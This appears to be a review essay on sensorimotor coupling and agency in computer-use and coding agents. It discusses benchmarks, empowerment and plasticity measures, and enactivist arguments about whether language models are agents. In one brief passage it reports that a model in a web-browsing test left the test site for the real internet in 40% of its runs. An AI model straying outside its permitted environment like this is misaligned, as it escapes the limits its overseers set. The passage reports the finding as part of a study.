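Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, recorded people doing office work on a Linux computer and tested whether models could understand the changes on the screen. In one test, the model received three shuffled screenshots and had to put them in order and decide whether one did not belong. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% of the sets from a single recording exactly right. Random guessing would get 8.3%.

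In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot came from a different recording. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the stray screenshot in 97.1% of these sets in its best configuration. In that configuration, it also ordered the other two correctly in only about half of the sets, little better than guessing between the two possible orders. Telling the models what the person was trying to do helped them find the stray screenshot but not order the others. Two of the weaker models often repeated the order in which they had received the screenshots, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their mistakes.

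In the other test, the model saw the screen just before and after a single action and had to identify the action. The table gives Gemini's scores for recognizing each kind of action, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false identifications.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 |
| Typing text | 0.93 |
| Drag | 0.75 |
| Scroll | 0.70 |
| Keyboard command | 0.66 |

Gemini did best of the eight models, but it recovered the exact keys of a keyboard command only 46.4% of the time. Some commands leave almost no visible trace. For example, saving a file may change only one character in the window's title.

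An agent's task is easier than this test because the agent knows which action it took, but harder because reviewers removed from the test every pair of screenshots in which the effect was unclear. The test also used other people's actions, so it measures how well a model reads changes on a screen and provides little evidence about what the model expects its own clicks to do.

Some scaffolds help the model with this comparison. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes one that draws red boxes around the regions that changed, describes the change in writing, and has a model judge whether the action achieved its goal. The prompt instructs the judging model to treat the description as the absolute truth, so a mistake in the description probably carries over into the verdict. NightWatch, the system by Su and colleagues that interrupts an agent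 when the screen changes, also has its small model compare the screens before and after an action to check whether it had any visible effect.

### Whose effect was it?

An agent can tell whether a page loaded because of its click or finished loading on its own only if it has some expectation of what its actions will do.

Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, showed how an agent could acquire such expectations from nothing. Their simulated agent has one motor, which turns a sensor that measures the distance to a wall. It starts without any knowledge of its body or surroundings and moves at random, while the wall occasionally shifts. From this experience, the software estimates how likely each combination of sensor reading $S$ and motor position $M$ is to follow each other combination,

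$$P(S_j, M_l \mid S_i, M_k),$$

and sorts the combinations into groups within which the agent can move about by using its motor. The simulation had 15 wall positions, and each group turned out to correspond to one of them. When the reading jumps from one group to another, no motor command could have caused the jump, so the agent can treat it as an outside event. If the wall never moved, the agent would have no reason to distinguish itself from an environment at all.

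The method works only if the wall moves less often than the agent does, because otherwise the software can't tell which transitions the motor produces. A coding agent alone with its files easily meets this condition, although it then has no outside changes to detect. A computer-use agent that acts every six seconds on a busy web page may not meet it, because there may be several outside changes for each of its actions. It could still recognize the effects of its actions if it had learned about them elsewhere, for instance during training, but it would have trouble learning them on the page.

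### Why predicting is not yet skilled use

Laflaquière and colleagues hold that mastering a sensorimotor contingency means knowing how motor commands transform sensory input, and they model this knowledge as prediction. Buhrmann and colleagues instead describe mastery as a set of tendencies that steer an agent towards suitable actions. The difference matters in practice because an agent might predict correctly and still choose badly.

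Nguyen and colleagues had an agent propose three actions at each step, then had the same model act as a judge and pick one. In some runs, the judge also received predictions, in words, of what each action would lead to. In others, it received the actual outcomes, which the researchers found by saving the state of the virtual machine, carrying out each proposed action and up to two more, taking screenshots, and restoring the machine. Some runs also included a tutorial for the task. The table shows success rates on 360 OSWorld tasks for the model Qwen3-VL-32B, with predictions two steps ahead.

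| What the judge sees of the future | No tutorial | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predicted descriptions | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| True screenshots | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Perfect knowledge of the future improved results by about three points without a tutorial and hardly at all with one. The predicted descriptions sometimes contained invented details, and they did not help once the agent had a tutorial.

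Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort 2,116 failed runs in which the judge saw true screenshots. The most common failure was that the agent stopped because it wrongly thought the task was complete. The second most common was failing to recognize progress. The judge often picked an action that had already failed, even though it could see a screenshot of the result. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar pattern in 150 failed runs from five public benchmarks. About 15% were not real failures, because the scoring was wrong or the task was broken. In the rest, agents failed more often at planning and checking results than at carrying out actions correctly.

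This is good evidence that predicting an effect is separate from using the prediction. It is weaker evidence that prediction is useless, because all the judges were Qwen models with no training in comparing possible futures. Also, on most desktop tasks, an agent can try an action, look at the result and undo it, which gives it the same information a step later. In a sample of tasks that the agent solved only with true screenshots, the screenshots helped when the step limit left no room to try alternatives, or when the effect was easy to see, such as a new file. Prediction should matter most for actions that an agent can't undo, such as sending a message, and these experiments did not test those separately.

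Choi and colleagues found that information about past effects can also do harm. They gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier successful runs that resembled its current situation. A second model labelled GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld and could give one run several labels.

| Failure | No memory | Full screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it succeeded | 82.6% | 75.0% |
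| Misreads the screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Misses an operation hidden in a menu or shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Clicks in the wrong place | 27.5% | 36.1% |

The screenshots helped the agent understand where it was but made it worse at acting. Choi and colleagues then stored only the small part of each screen where an action had taken effect, together with the action and its purpose. The agent succeeded at tasks a third more often than with full screenshots, and all four kinds of failure were less common than without any memory. The cropped record pairs an action with its effect, which makes it much closer to a sensorimotor contingency than a picture of the whole screen. The smaller pictures also distracted the agent less, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

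### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known experiment on how an agent learns what its actions will change is Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 study of ten pairs of kittens. Most of the kittens were kept in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Then, for three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped cylinder, harnessed to one end of a pivoting bar. Its partner rode in a small gondola at the other end, which the mechanism moved whenever the first kitten walked or turned. Both kittens therefore saw much the same moving patterns, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

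The researchers tested each pair once the walking kitten had begun to stretch out its paws when lowered towards a surface. The passive kittens did not do this. On a glass floor with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other, the walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose each side about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally.

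Held and Hein concluded that animals need visual input that changes with their own movements to learn to guide those movements by sight. Critics have suggested that a kitten that sits in a gondola for hours may stop paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens that could not walk around, but had moving toy cars to watch, still learned to avoid the deep side. Critics have also suggested that the passive kittens may have seen depth without being able to use it to guide their paws, which would explain why they recovered so quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about skilled movement than about seeing, much like the studies of reversing goggles.

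Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney, of DeepMind and Google Research, ran a version of this experiment with learning programs in 2021. Two programs used the same method to learn Atari video games from the same stream of experience, but only one chose the moves. The passive program often did far worse. An active program that overrates a move will try it and discover the mistake, but the passive program can't test a move it overrates unless the active one happens to make it, so its mistakes persist. Attention can't explain this result, since both programs processed the same data in the same way.

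### How a skill grows

If perceiving something requires mastering its contingencies (how sensations change with action), as sensorimotor theory holds, it is unclear how anyone could begin to perceive something new. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues, 2014) answers with Jean Piaget's theory of equilibration, on which learners always start from a skill that partly works.

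Piaget's standard example is a baby learning to feed. The baby can suck from birth, and takes the mother's breast into this existing skill, which Piaget called assimilation. But it does not yet latch on well, so the sucking gradually adjusts to the shape and feel of the breast, which he called accommodation. Piaget wrote a settled skill as a cycle,

$$A \times A' \to B, \quad B \times B' \to C, \quad \dots, \quad Z \times Z' \to A,$$

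in which each unprimed letter is something the baby does and each primed letter something in the world that this activity needs. Sucking needs the breast and leads to swallowing, which needs milk and leads to breathing, and so on round. Success means that the cycle closes and can start again.

A new object can disturb the cycle. A bottle has a different texture and shape, so the baby may develop a second version of the skill for it. A toy does not fit the skill at all, and after some failed attempts the baby comes to treat things it can suck differently from things it can only grasp or chew. Equilibration is the process of regaining stability after such a disturbance, with richer skills than before. Piaget distinguished obstacles, which block an existing skill, from gaps, for which the learner has no skill yet. An agent that had already adapted to every possible disturbance would have nothing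 left to learn, but Piaget considered this state unattainable.

Two features of this account matter for machines. The disturbances come from the learner's own encounters with the world, and the learner itself can tell whether an attempt worked, because the cycle either closes or breaks down. Di Paolo and colleagues consider this self-evaluation necessary for open-ended learning.

### Three sources of a model's skill

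A language-model agent can acquire its skill from other people's records, from its own trial and error, or from text in its context window.

A model trained on records of actions that someone else chose is only partly like the passive kitten in the gondola. The kitten saw the results of its partner's movements but had no access to the commands behind them. A record of a person's work on a computer includes every click along with its result, so a model can learn which actions lead to which changes, but it does not see the results of its own mistakes.

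Hu and colleagues give the standard estimate of how much this costs. Suppose a model that imitates demonstrations makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. If it recovers after every mistake, it makes about $H\epsilon$ of them. But a mistake can take it to screens that no demonstrator ever reached, where it has nothing to imitate. In the worst case, the total cost then grows with

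$$H^2\epsilon.$$

A model that makes one mistake per thousand steps will make a mistake in about one in ten runs of a 100-step task. If each mistake ruins up to 100 steps, the model loses up to 10 steps per run on average, compared with 0.1 if it always recovered.

Reinforcement learning lets the model act and learn from the results, including situations caused by its own mistakes, much as the active kitten did. However, Hu and colleagues note that computer-use agents typically receive a reward only at the end of a task, after 50 to 200 steps, and only for complete success. A baby that fails to latch on finds out at once, but the model has to learn which of up to 200 actions was wrong from a single yes or no. Training in a live environment can better expose the model to the consequences of its timing, as it did for Schneider and colleagues' game-playing model.

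The last source leaves the weights unchanged. An agent that reads an error message and changes its command has adapted, but only for as long as the message stays in its context. On ScienceBoard, a written tutorial raised the success rate of Nguyen and colleagues' simplest agent from 14.8% to 36.1% with Qwen3-VL-32B, mostly by helping it propose better actions. A person adjusting to new glasses would gain much less from a description of the lenses. The model probably already knew how to click and type, and lacked only facts about the program.

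In Piaget's terms, a model with fixed weights can assimilate a new program into what it already does. It can accommodate the program, changing its behaviour to fit, only through text in its context, and it loses that change when the scaffold discards the text. An agent can save notes on what it found out for later sessions, but it has to reread them each time, whereas a person can use a practised skill without looking it up.

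### The case against passive training

Rafiee and Sutton think mainstream artificial intelligence has neglected experience, meaning continual interaction in which an agent gathers its own data. Supervised learning uses examples that people collected and labelled. They argue that language models mostly imitate patterns in human text and can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. Reinforcement learning comes closer to enactive ideas because the agent learns from the effects of its actions, including much later ones. A controller that tracks a target can measure its current error, but a reinforcement learner can learn whether an action was good given everything that followed.

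Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow follows green and red follows yellow. If the light breaks, knowing the sequence doesn't help the system diagnose the fault or stop the traffic. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that a model that continues patterns differs in kind, not only in accuracy, from one that can work out what to do when a pattern fails.

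Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues made a related argument in 2024 based on active inference. In this theory, an organism continually predicts its own sensory input, perceives by revising predictions that turn out wrong, and acts by changing the world until its predictions come true. Organisms learn by intervening, so their predictions concern what they can bring about and which outcomes matter to them. Generative AI systems instead learn passively from text and images that others produced. Pezzulo and colleagues think these systems' knowledge therefore lacks the grounding in action that gives things meaning for a living creature.

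Both arguments describe pretraining fairly well but fit current agents less well, because developers now also train models on runs in which the models themselves clicked, typed and failed. A coding agent that runs a failing program, reads the error and repairs the fault is responding to a broken pattern, which such systems can't do according to the traffic-light example. The agent's dependence on an external signal to find the fault is not an objection by itself, since an animal also finds out from the world whether its action worked.

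Most of what language models know still comes from pretraining, and their weights usually stop changing once developers release them. Rafiee and Sutton describe the world as so much larger than any agent that it always seems to be changing, so the agent has to keep learning. An agent with fixed weights can keep up only through its context. Rafiee and Sutton also do not think reinforcement learning is enough. Designers choose the reward, so the standard of success still comes from outside the agent.

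Rafiee and Sutton admit that their proposal is not yet testable. They leave open which benchmarks would distinguish skilful engagement from reproducing patterns, and whether a software agent with tools has a body in the relevant sense.

### An indicator of embodiment

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They treat each as evidence of consciousness, not proof. One is embodiment, which a system has if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control. This doesn't require a physical body, so an agent that works only with files or screens could have it.

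The indicator requires a system both to know what its actions will change and to use that knowledge, and the evidence above separates the two. Computer-use agents have some knowledge of what a click will do, but Nguyen and colleagues' agents made little use of correct information about the future when choosing an action. Coding agents do better, since an agent that runs a test to find a fault chooses the command for what it is likely to reveal. But they often accept a result that conflicts with what they expected, so their expectations have less influence on how they interpret their input. Whether trained weights contain a model of these effects or only habits that work is the same question that divides O'Regan and Noë from stricter enactivists.

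Robots that use a method like VLASH fit the indicator's wording most clearly, because each new movement depends on a prediction of where the arm will be. A smart speaker with echo cancellation also fits it, though few people would regard one as embodied in any interesting sense. Butlin and colleagues could answer that the indicator counts only alongside the others, or that the speaker's model covers too narrow a range of effects. The second answer would require them to specify how varied a system's actions and their effects have to be.

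## Ways to measure coupling

Information theory can measure, in bits, how varied a system's actions and their effects are. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### What an agent's actions can change

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) gives the standard definition for $k$ actions in a row, which in shorter notation is

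$$\mathcal{E}_k(s) = \max_{p(\mathbf{A})} I(\mathbf{A};\, O \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation the agent starts from, $\mathbf{A}$ the sequence of its next $k$ actions and $O$ what it observes after the last of them. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. For one press on a panel with four buttons, it comes to:

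| What the buttons do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each lights a different lamp | 2 bits |
| Two light a red lamp and two a green one | 1 bit |
| Each lights its own lamp half the time, and otherwise one of the four at random | 0.45 bits |
| All light the same lamp | 0 bits |

Counting outcomes is harder in text because many different sentences can describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, convert each observation and action into a list of numbers and train a network to pick out which of several observations really came later. They estimate an action's influence from how much better the network does when it sees the action. Empowerment is normally the maximum influence an agent could have, but they measure the influence of the actions the agent really takes. In two text games where they could also compute the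 influence directly, their estimates ranked the situations in much the same order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

Agents that reasoned step by step scored 0.19 bits in a grid-navigation game, compared with 0.01 bits without reasoning. On a shopping site where the agent had to find a username and password and log in, typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. Real influence can't be negative, so the negative score comes from the approximation. The difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

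Song and colleagues also found two cases in which the score was a misleading measure of ability. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages raised their scores. In a web-browsing test, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs and reached a wide range of irrelevant pages. These agents did influence what they observed, so their scores are still evidence of a closed loop, but poor evidence of mastery.

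A coding agent can have very high empowerment without much contact with its environment. If it runs a command that prints back 100 characters it chose from an alphabet of 64, that one action carries 600 bits into its next observation. The definition also counts steps, not elapsed time, so a chess player has the same empowerment by post as at a board. An agent can therefore have high empowerment in an environment that does nothing until the agent acts.

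To be sensitive to time, the measure would have to count only the actions an agent can finish before the opportunity passes. In Chen and Wang's notification task, the choice between clicking and not clicking could carry up to one bit while the screen was paused. In the live version, it carried zero bits because Qwen3.8-27B always answered too late.

### What observations change in the agent

A pilot wearing a blindfold can still move the plane, so empowerment covers only half of a coupled loop. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, add the other half, which they call plasticity. In machine learning, the word usually refers to a network's ability to keep learning, but here it means the influence of observations on actions:

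$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

For each action $A_i$, the formula measures how many bits of information the observations so far provide about that action, beyond what the agent's earlier actions provide. A script that runs the same way whatever it observes has zero plasticity.

Suppose a file contains either the letter "a" or the letter "b", with equal probability. An agent prints the file and types the same letter into another file. Its plasticity is 1 bit. If the file always contains "a", the agent may still read and copy it, but its plasticity is 0 because what it types can be predicted without the observation. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment, where the same history always leads to the same observation. A coding agent working alone on a fixed set of files is often in a nearly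 deterministic environment, so its plasticity would be close to zero even if every error message shaped its next command.

They concede this may look puzzling, and suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs. A more practical remedy for a coding agent would be to run it on many folders that differ in ways it can't know beforehand, so that each observation gives it new information.

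Coupling requires influence in both directions, from the environment to the agent (plasticity) and from the agent to the environment (empowerment). Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, computed what an agent would do if it maximized only plasticity. In a world with two states and two actions, it reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity out of a possible 1, and its empowerment fell to 0. In a larger grid world, the agent could enter a room where its moves worked normally or one where every move landed it on a random square. It went to the random room, where it always had something new to react to but couldn't control where it landed.

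Abel and colleagues also show that the two quantities trade off against each other. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and the lever does nothing. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing about the coin from the light. An agent can't maximize both over the same stretch of time, but it can have some of each, and coupling requires only that neither is zero.

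This framework assumes that agent and environment exchange signals in discrete steps. It can show that a turn-based agent is coupled in the stepwise sense, but not whether the agent meets Wheeler's stricter requirement of influence at every moment.

### Transfer entropy in a running robot

Transfer entropy estimates influence from recordings of a system as it runs. For two signals $X$ and $Y$, it measures how much the current value of $X$ helps to predict the next value of $Y$, beyond what the current value of $Y$ already shows:

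$$T_{X \to Y} = \sum p(y_{t+1}, y_t, x_t)\, \log_2 \frac{p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t, x_t)}{p(y_{t+1} \mid y_t)}.$$

If someone sets a switch to on or off at random every second and a lamp shows the switch's position one second later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit per second from switch to lamp and 0 from lamp to switch. If the person instead alternates between on and off, the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. The switch still controls the lamp, but the lamp's own past now predicts its future perfectly.

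Schmidt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrapping Perception using Information Theory*, studied Puppy, a four-legged robot, running on different surfaces. Puppy has motors in its hips but not in its springy knees, and sensors for joint angles and foot pressure. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, describe how the group calculated transfer entropy between every pair of motors and sensors, in both directions.

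With random motor commands, the strongest flows ran from each motor to its own hip joint, with weaker ones to the knees and feet. These flows reflect the robot's body, and Hoffmann and Pfeifer liken them to Buhrmann and colleagues' sensorimotor environment. When the robot used a coordinated gait, the flows grew larger and their pattern changed. In a gait for turning left, for example, the right hind leg dominated. Changing the gait altered the pattern more than changing the ground from plastic foil to polystyrene foam or rubber. Programs trained to identify the ground did significantly worse with the sensor readings alone than when they also took the gait into account.

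This is good evidence that what a body senses depends on how it moves. It is weaker evidence of coupling, because the robot had strong flows from motors to sensors even though its commands were random and nothing it sensed could change them.

Transfer entropy can miss influence when control is good. If a heater kept a room at exactly 20 °C whatever the weather, the temperature would never vary, so transfer entropy to and from it would be zero. Transfer entropy can also be positive when $X$ does not influence $Y$, for instance when a third signal reaches $X$ first and $Y$ a moment later.

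For a coding agent, the main obstacle is that commands and results rarely repeat word for word, so there are no frequencies to count. A researcher could sort commands into a few kinds, such as reading, editing and testing, and results into successes and failures, then check whether a failed test makes an edit more likely. This analysis would depend heavily on the chosen categories and need many runs.

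### A mouse that stops obeying

Some cognitive scientists look for coupling in the statistics of a single movement. They distinguish component-dominant systems, in which parts with fixed jobs pass results to each other, from interaction-dominant systems, in which the parts continually change one another's behavior. They hold that a skilled person and a tool can form one interaction-dominant system.

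*A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) used a computer mouse to test the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that a carpenter at work attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer until something goes wrong with it. Six students tried to keep a dot near the centre of the screen while counting backwards aloud by threes. The dot always moved away from the mouse pointer, so they had to steer it by chasing it. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped randomly around its correct position for three seconds. A motion tracker recorded the students' hand movements throughout.

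The researchers analysed the hand's sideways acceleration with a method called detrended fluctuation analysis:

1. Add up the measurements one after another, to get a running total.
2. Cut the total into blocks of $n$ measurements and subtract the straight-line trend from each block.
3. Calculate the typical size $F(n)$ of what remains, and repeat for other values of $n$.
4. Find the exponent $\alpha$ in the relation $F(n) \propto n^{\alpha}$.

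White noise is a series whose values are unrelated to one another. Its $\alpha$ is 0.5, so blocks four times as long have fluctuations twice as large. In pink noise, or 1/f noise, $\alpha$ is 1 and blocks four times as long have fluctuations four times as large, because each value remains related to values far in the past. Researchers in this tradition take pink noise as a sign of an interaction-dominant system. They argue, as *The Over-Extended Mind?* reports, that no single component can produce pink noise.

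The exponent fell to barely above 0.5 during the disturbance and recovered afterwards. In a second experiment, the nine participants with usable data counted more slowly during a six-second disturbance, which suggests that the mouse had started to take up their attention. Dotov and colleagues conclude that hand and mouse worked as one system until the disturbance partly broke it up. They had predicted a complete change to white noise, and they attribute the smaller change to the mouse remaining usable.

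The inference from the exponent to the conclusion is the weak point. *Mouse tracking performance*, a methods paper, says only that such correlations "are thought to indicate" interaction-dominant systems. A sum of independent random signals, some fading within a tenth of a second and others only over ten seconds, produces nearly the same pattern, even though the signals never interact. The disturbance also consisted of random jumps, so a hand that followed the pointer as closely as ever would have moved more randomly too. The researchers say that the flow of interaction between mouse and hand became less complex, not smaller, so in Beer's sense the person and the mouse were coupled throughout.

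Pink noise is a poor measure of coupling in language-model agents. A computer-use agent usually sends the pointer straight to its coordinates, which leaves no continuous movement to analyse. Its response times do form a series, but they depend partly on how busy the server is. The result could be badly misleading for a robot arm, because an arm that replayed a recording of a person's movements with its cameras off would reproduce the person's pink noise exactly, despite having no visual feedback.

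### Cutting, delaying and replacing

An experimenter can also test for coupling by interfering with the loop. Causal theorists write $\mathrm{do}(o)$ for setting an observation to the value $o$, as opposed to waiting for that value to occur. The environment influences the agent if, for some pair of observations,

$$p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(o)) \neq p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(o')),$$

and the agent influences the environment if the same holds with actions and observations exchanged. Both have to be true for the two to be coupled.

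The heated room with the proportional controller shows how this works and how it can fail. The table gives the temperature the room settles at when the sensor works and when someone freezes its reading at 18.3 °C.

| Sensor | 10 °C outdoors | 0 °C outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 18.3 °C | 16.7 °C |
| Frozen | 18.3 °C | 8.3 °C |

A heater's feedback loop makes a visible difference only when something disturbs the room's temperature. As long as the weather stays the same, disconnecting the sensor has no effect, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the heater never needed it.

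Coding agents fixed almost as many familiar bugs without test results as with them, which also suggested that observations had little influence. But replacing a tool's results with false ones often changed the agents' answers, so replacement is the more sensitive test of whether observations influence an agent. There is seldom any doubt that a coding agent's actions affect what it later observes, since a file normally changes only when someone edits it.

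A well-designed replacement can also identify which part of the input matters. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes an experiment by Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues on how bees steer through narrow gaps. They flew bees down a corridor with vertical markers on both walls and controlled how close the bees flew to either wall by changing the spacing of the markers. Spacing also affects contrast, so they adjusted the markers' colour to hold the overall contrast steady, and the bees still followed the spacing. An experimenter could similarly change how far the page moves for a given scroll command, as one scaffold did by accident, and check whether a computer-use agent corrects for it.

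Interventions can also mislead. A strange input may confuse an agent for reasons unrelated to the loop, so interpreting a drop in performance requires a control in which the agent receives the same input but cannot influence it. The kitten in the gondola was such a control. The Replay condition in Chen and Wang's tests was a related one, which kept the changing screen but removed the penalty for answering late. The result also depends on which changes the experimenter tries. For example, an agent might respond to every change in a file's contents but not to the passing of an hour. Abel and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining an agent's plasticity relative to a set of environments, which an experimenter can generate by intervening on a single one.

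Adding a delay before each action is the intervention most relevant to turn-based agents, because it tests how much timing matters, which the information measures leave out. Ten extra seconds before each command would hardly affect a coding agent if nothing else is changing its files, but would make a robot arm miss a moving bowl.

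## Whether coupling of this kind amounts to agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that an agent does more than stand in a loop with its environment. It compares a person who dives off a cliff with a person who falls off it. Both reach the water in much the same way, and gravity causes most of the motion in both cases, but only the dive is an action. Transfer entropy and similar measures could hardly distinguish the two without recordings of many nearly identical plunges.

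"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a loose description that most definitions share, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. An agent must therefore distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and act by norms that arise from its own organization. A cell that water seeps into is an individual, but it isn't doing anything. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it makes its own parts, drives its own movement, and needs the sugar to stay alive.

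### Regulating a loop

It is tempting to identify the source of an action with whatever supplies the energy. A gliding bird is a counterexample, since it lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues ask instead which side changes the terms of the interaction. They describe agent and environment as a coupled pair, much as Beer does, and add a third equation:

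$$\dot{x}_A = F_Q(x_A, x_E), \qquad \dot{x}_E = G_Q(x_A, x_E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(x_A), \quad p \in Q.$$

Here $Q$ is the set of conditions that determine how the agent and the environment affect each other, such as solid ground underfoot, and $p$ is a condition that the agent alters over a period $T$. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, but the third distinguishes them, because an agent changes these conditions systematically and an environment normally doesn't. For example, a diver uses leg muscles to go from standing to free fall, and can then let gravity produce the rest of the motion.

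Barandiaran and colleagues call such a change modulation, and they call it regulation when it serves the agent's own norms. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body and alter its contact with things, but they serve no norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, she meets its need, but the mother is regulating, not the kitten.

A thermostat with fixed settings doesn't even modulate its coupling to the room, because it can't change its gain or target temperature, which are among the conditions in $Q$. A language-model agent can change such conditions. If it finds a project's tests slow and writes a script that runs only the relevant ones, the files affect it differently from then on. If it starts a program that reports every change to a file, those reports can draw its attention somewhat as a flicker draws a person's eye. Whether these changes count as regulation depends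 on whose norm they serve.

Barandiaran and colleagues also exclude norms that one part of a system enforces regardless of the state of the whole, and treat them as outside constraints. A scaffold's two-minute limit on every command would be such a norm, even if we count the scaffold as part of the agent.

### Habits that keep themselves going

A bacterium's norms come from its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because processes other than metabolism can also form a network in which each needs the others to continue. Enactivists who write about sensorimotor autonomy look for such networks in behaviour, and habits are the simplest example.

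A habit in this sense is a pattern of sensing and moving that persists by recreating the conditions for its own performance. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, illustrate this kind of cycle with a bouncing basketball. The player pushes the ball down, gets a hand ready while it bounces, and receives it on the way up, which puts the ball in position for the next push. Because a habit fades without repetition, circumstances can be good or bad for it, depending on whether they let it continue. Circumstances that are good for a habit need not be good for the body. Smoking, for example, sustains itself effectively while harming the smoker.

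On this theory, a person is a large mesh of habits that support, interrupt and call for one another. The mesh counts as a sensorimotor agent if it changes how the person deals with the world in ways that keep the mesh intact.

Woolford and Egbert built a simplified version of this idea into a robot controller:

1. Each unit of the controller stores past stretches of sensing and moving that led from one kind of situation to another.
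2. One unit at a time drives the motors, and makes the robot act much as it did when it was last in a similar state.
3. Control passes from unit to unit through a network.
4. The controller strengthens the stored stretches that support the network as a whole and weakens those that don't.

Woolford and Egbert's robot finds new things to try by moving at random. It learned a version of an object-discrimination task that Beer had studied with evolved agents. An evolutionary algorithm needs an external score, but the robot learned without one, within its own lifetime, by adjusting to what its controller needed.

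This is good evidence that a system can learn a task without anyone scoring its attempts. It is weaker evidence that the robot's norms are its own, because the researchers supplied the network that the controller preserves. If a user's choice of goal is a reason to deny that a coding agent has its own norms, the researchers' choice of network also gives reason to doubt that the robot does. The robot also loses little if the network breaks down, since the program would keep running.

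Self-sustaining patterns are easy to find in language models. In Gumaan's experiments, the text of a failed tool call made small models more likely to make the same call again. If every repetition has this effect, an agent stuck in the loop has a habit in the minimal sense. But nothing in the agent acts to protect the loop, which disappears with the context. Enactivists therefore don't consider a single habit enough for full agency.

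### The argument against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces itself, or at least sustains itself, as an individual. A language model depends on people and their tools to exist and keep running.
2. An agent's norms come from its own precarious existence. A language model's standards come from outside, through the error measure and the human ratings that shaped it in training.
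3. An agent is the source of its interactions. A language model has no internal state and only responds to prompts.
4. Therefore a language model is not an agent in the sense in which living things are agents.

On individuality, they point out that it is hard to say what the individual would be. The text changes with every prompt, the network is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware can run other programs. Adding a scaffold doesn't make this easier, because developers can run a thousand copies of a coding agent from the same weights, or switch to another model halfway through a task and give it the same record.

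Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must draw its own boundary. If an observer had to draw it, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on. This regress shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not that all must, because living observers can end the regress and then draw boundaries around machines. A machine's dependence on others can't be the whole objection to calling it an agent either, since a kitten depends on its mother, although the kitten does make its own cells.

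The premise about norms is stronger. Barandiaran and Almendros call language models purpose-structured, because they learned from texts full of people's purposes, and purpose-bound, because later training keeps their output within limits that people find sensible. They deny that the models have purposes, since nothing a model does puts it at risk. One could object that natural selection gave the bacterium its need for sugar much as training gave the model its tendencies. The best enactivist answer is that a norm's origin matters less than what sustains it now, and the bacterium still needs sugar because it falls apart without it.

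Barandiaran and colleagues count even social norms as a person's own if the person adopts them, can succeed or fail by them, and is affected by the result. By that test, a machine isn't disqualified by having a training history or a goal set by a user. The obstacle is that a coding agent that fails to fix a bug is no worse off than one that succeeds. The two differ only in the text they have accumulated, which the scaffold may discard when the task ends.

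Barandiaran and Almendros also claim that language models can often find their own errors when asked but never notice them unprompted. Cetoli's experiment supports this for models that only write, which almost never reported the words that software had swapped in their text. The claim is not true of coding agents, which can read a failed test and revise the repair without being asked.

### Whether a language-model agent has internal state

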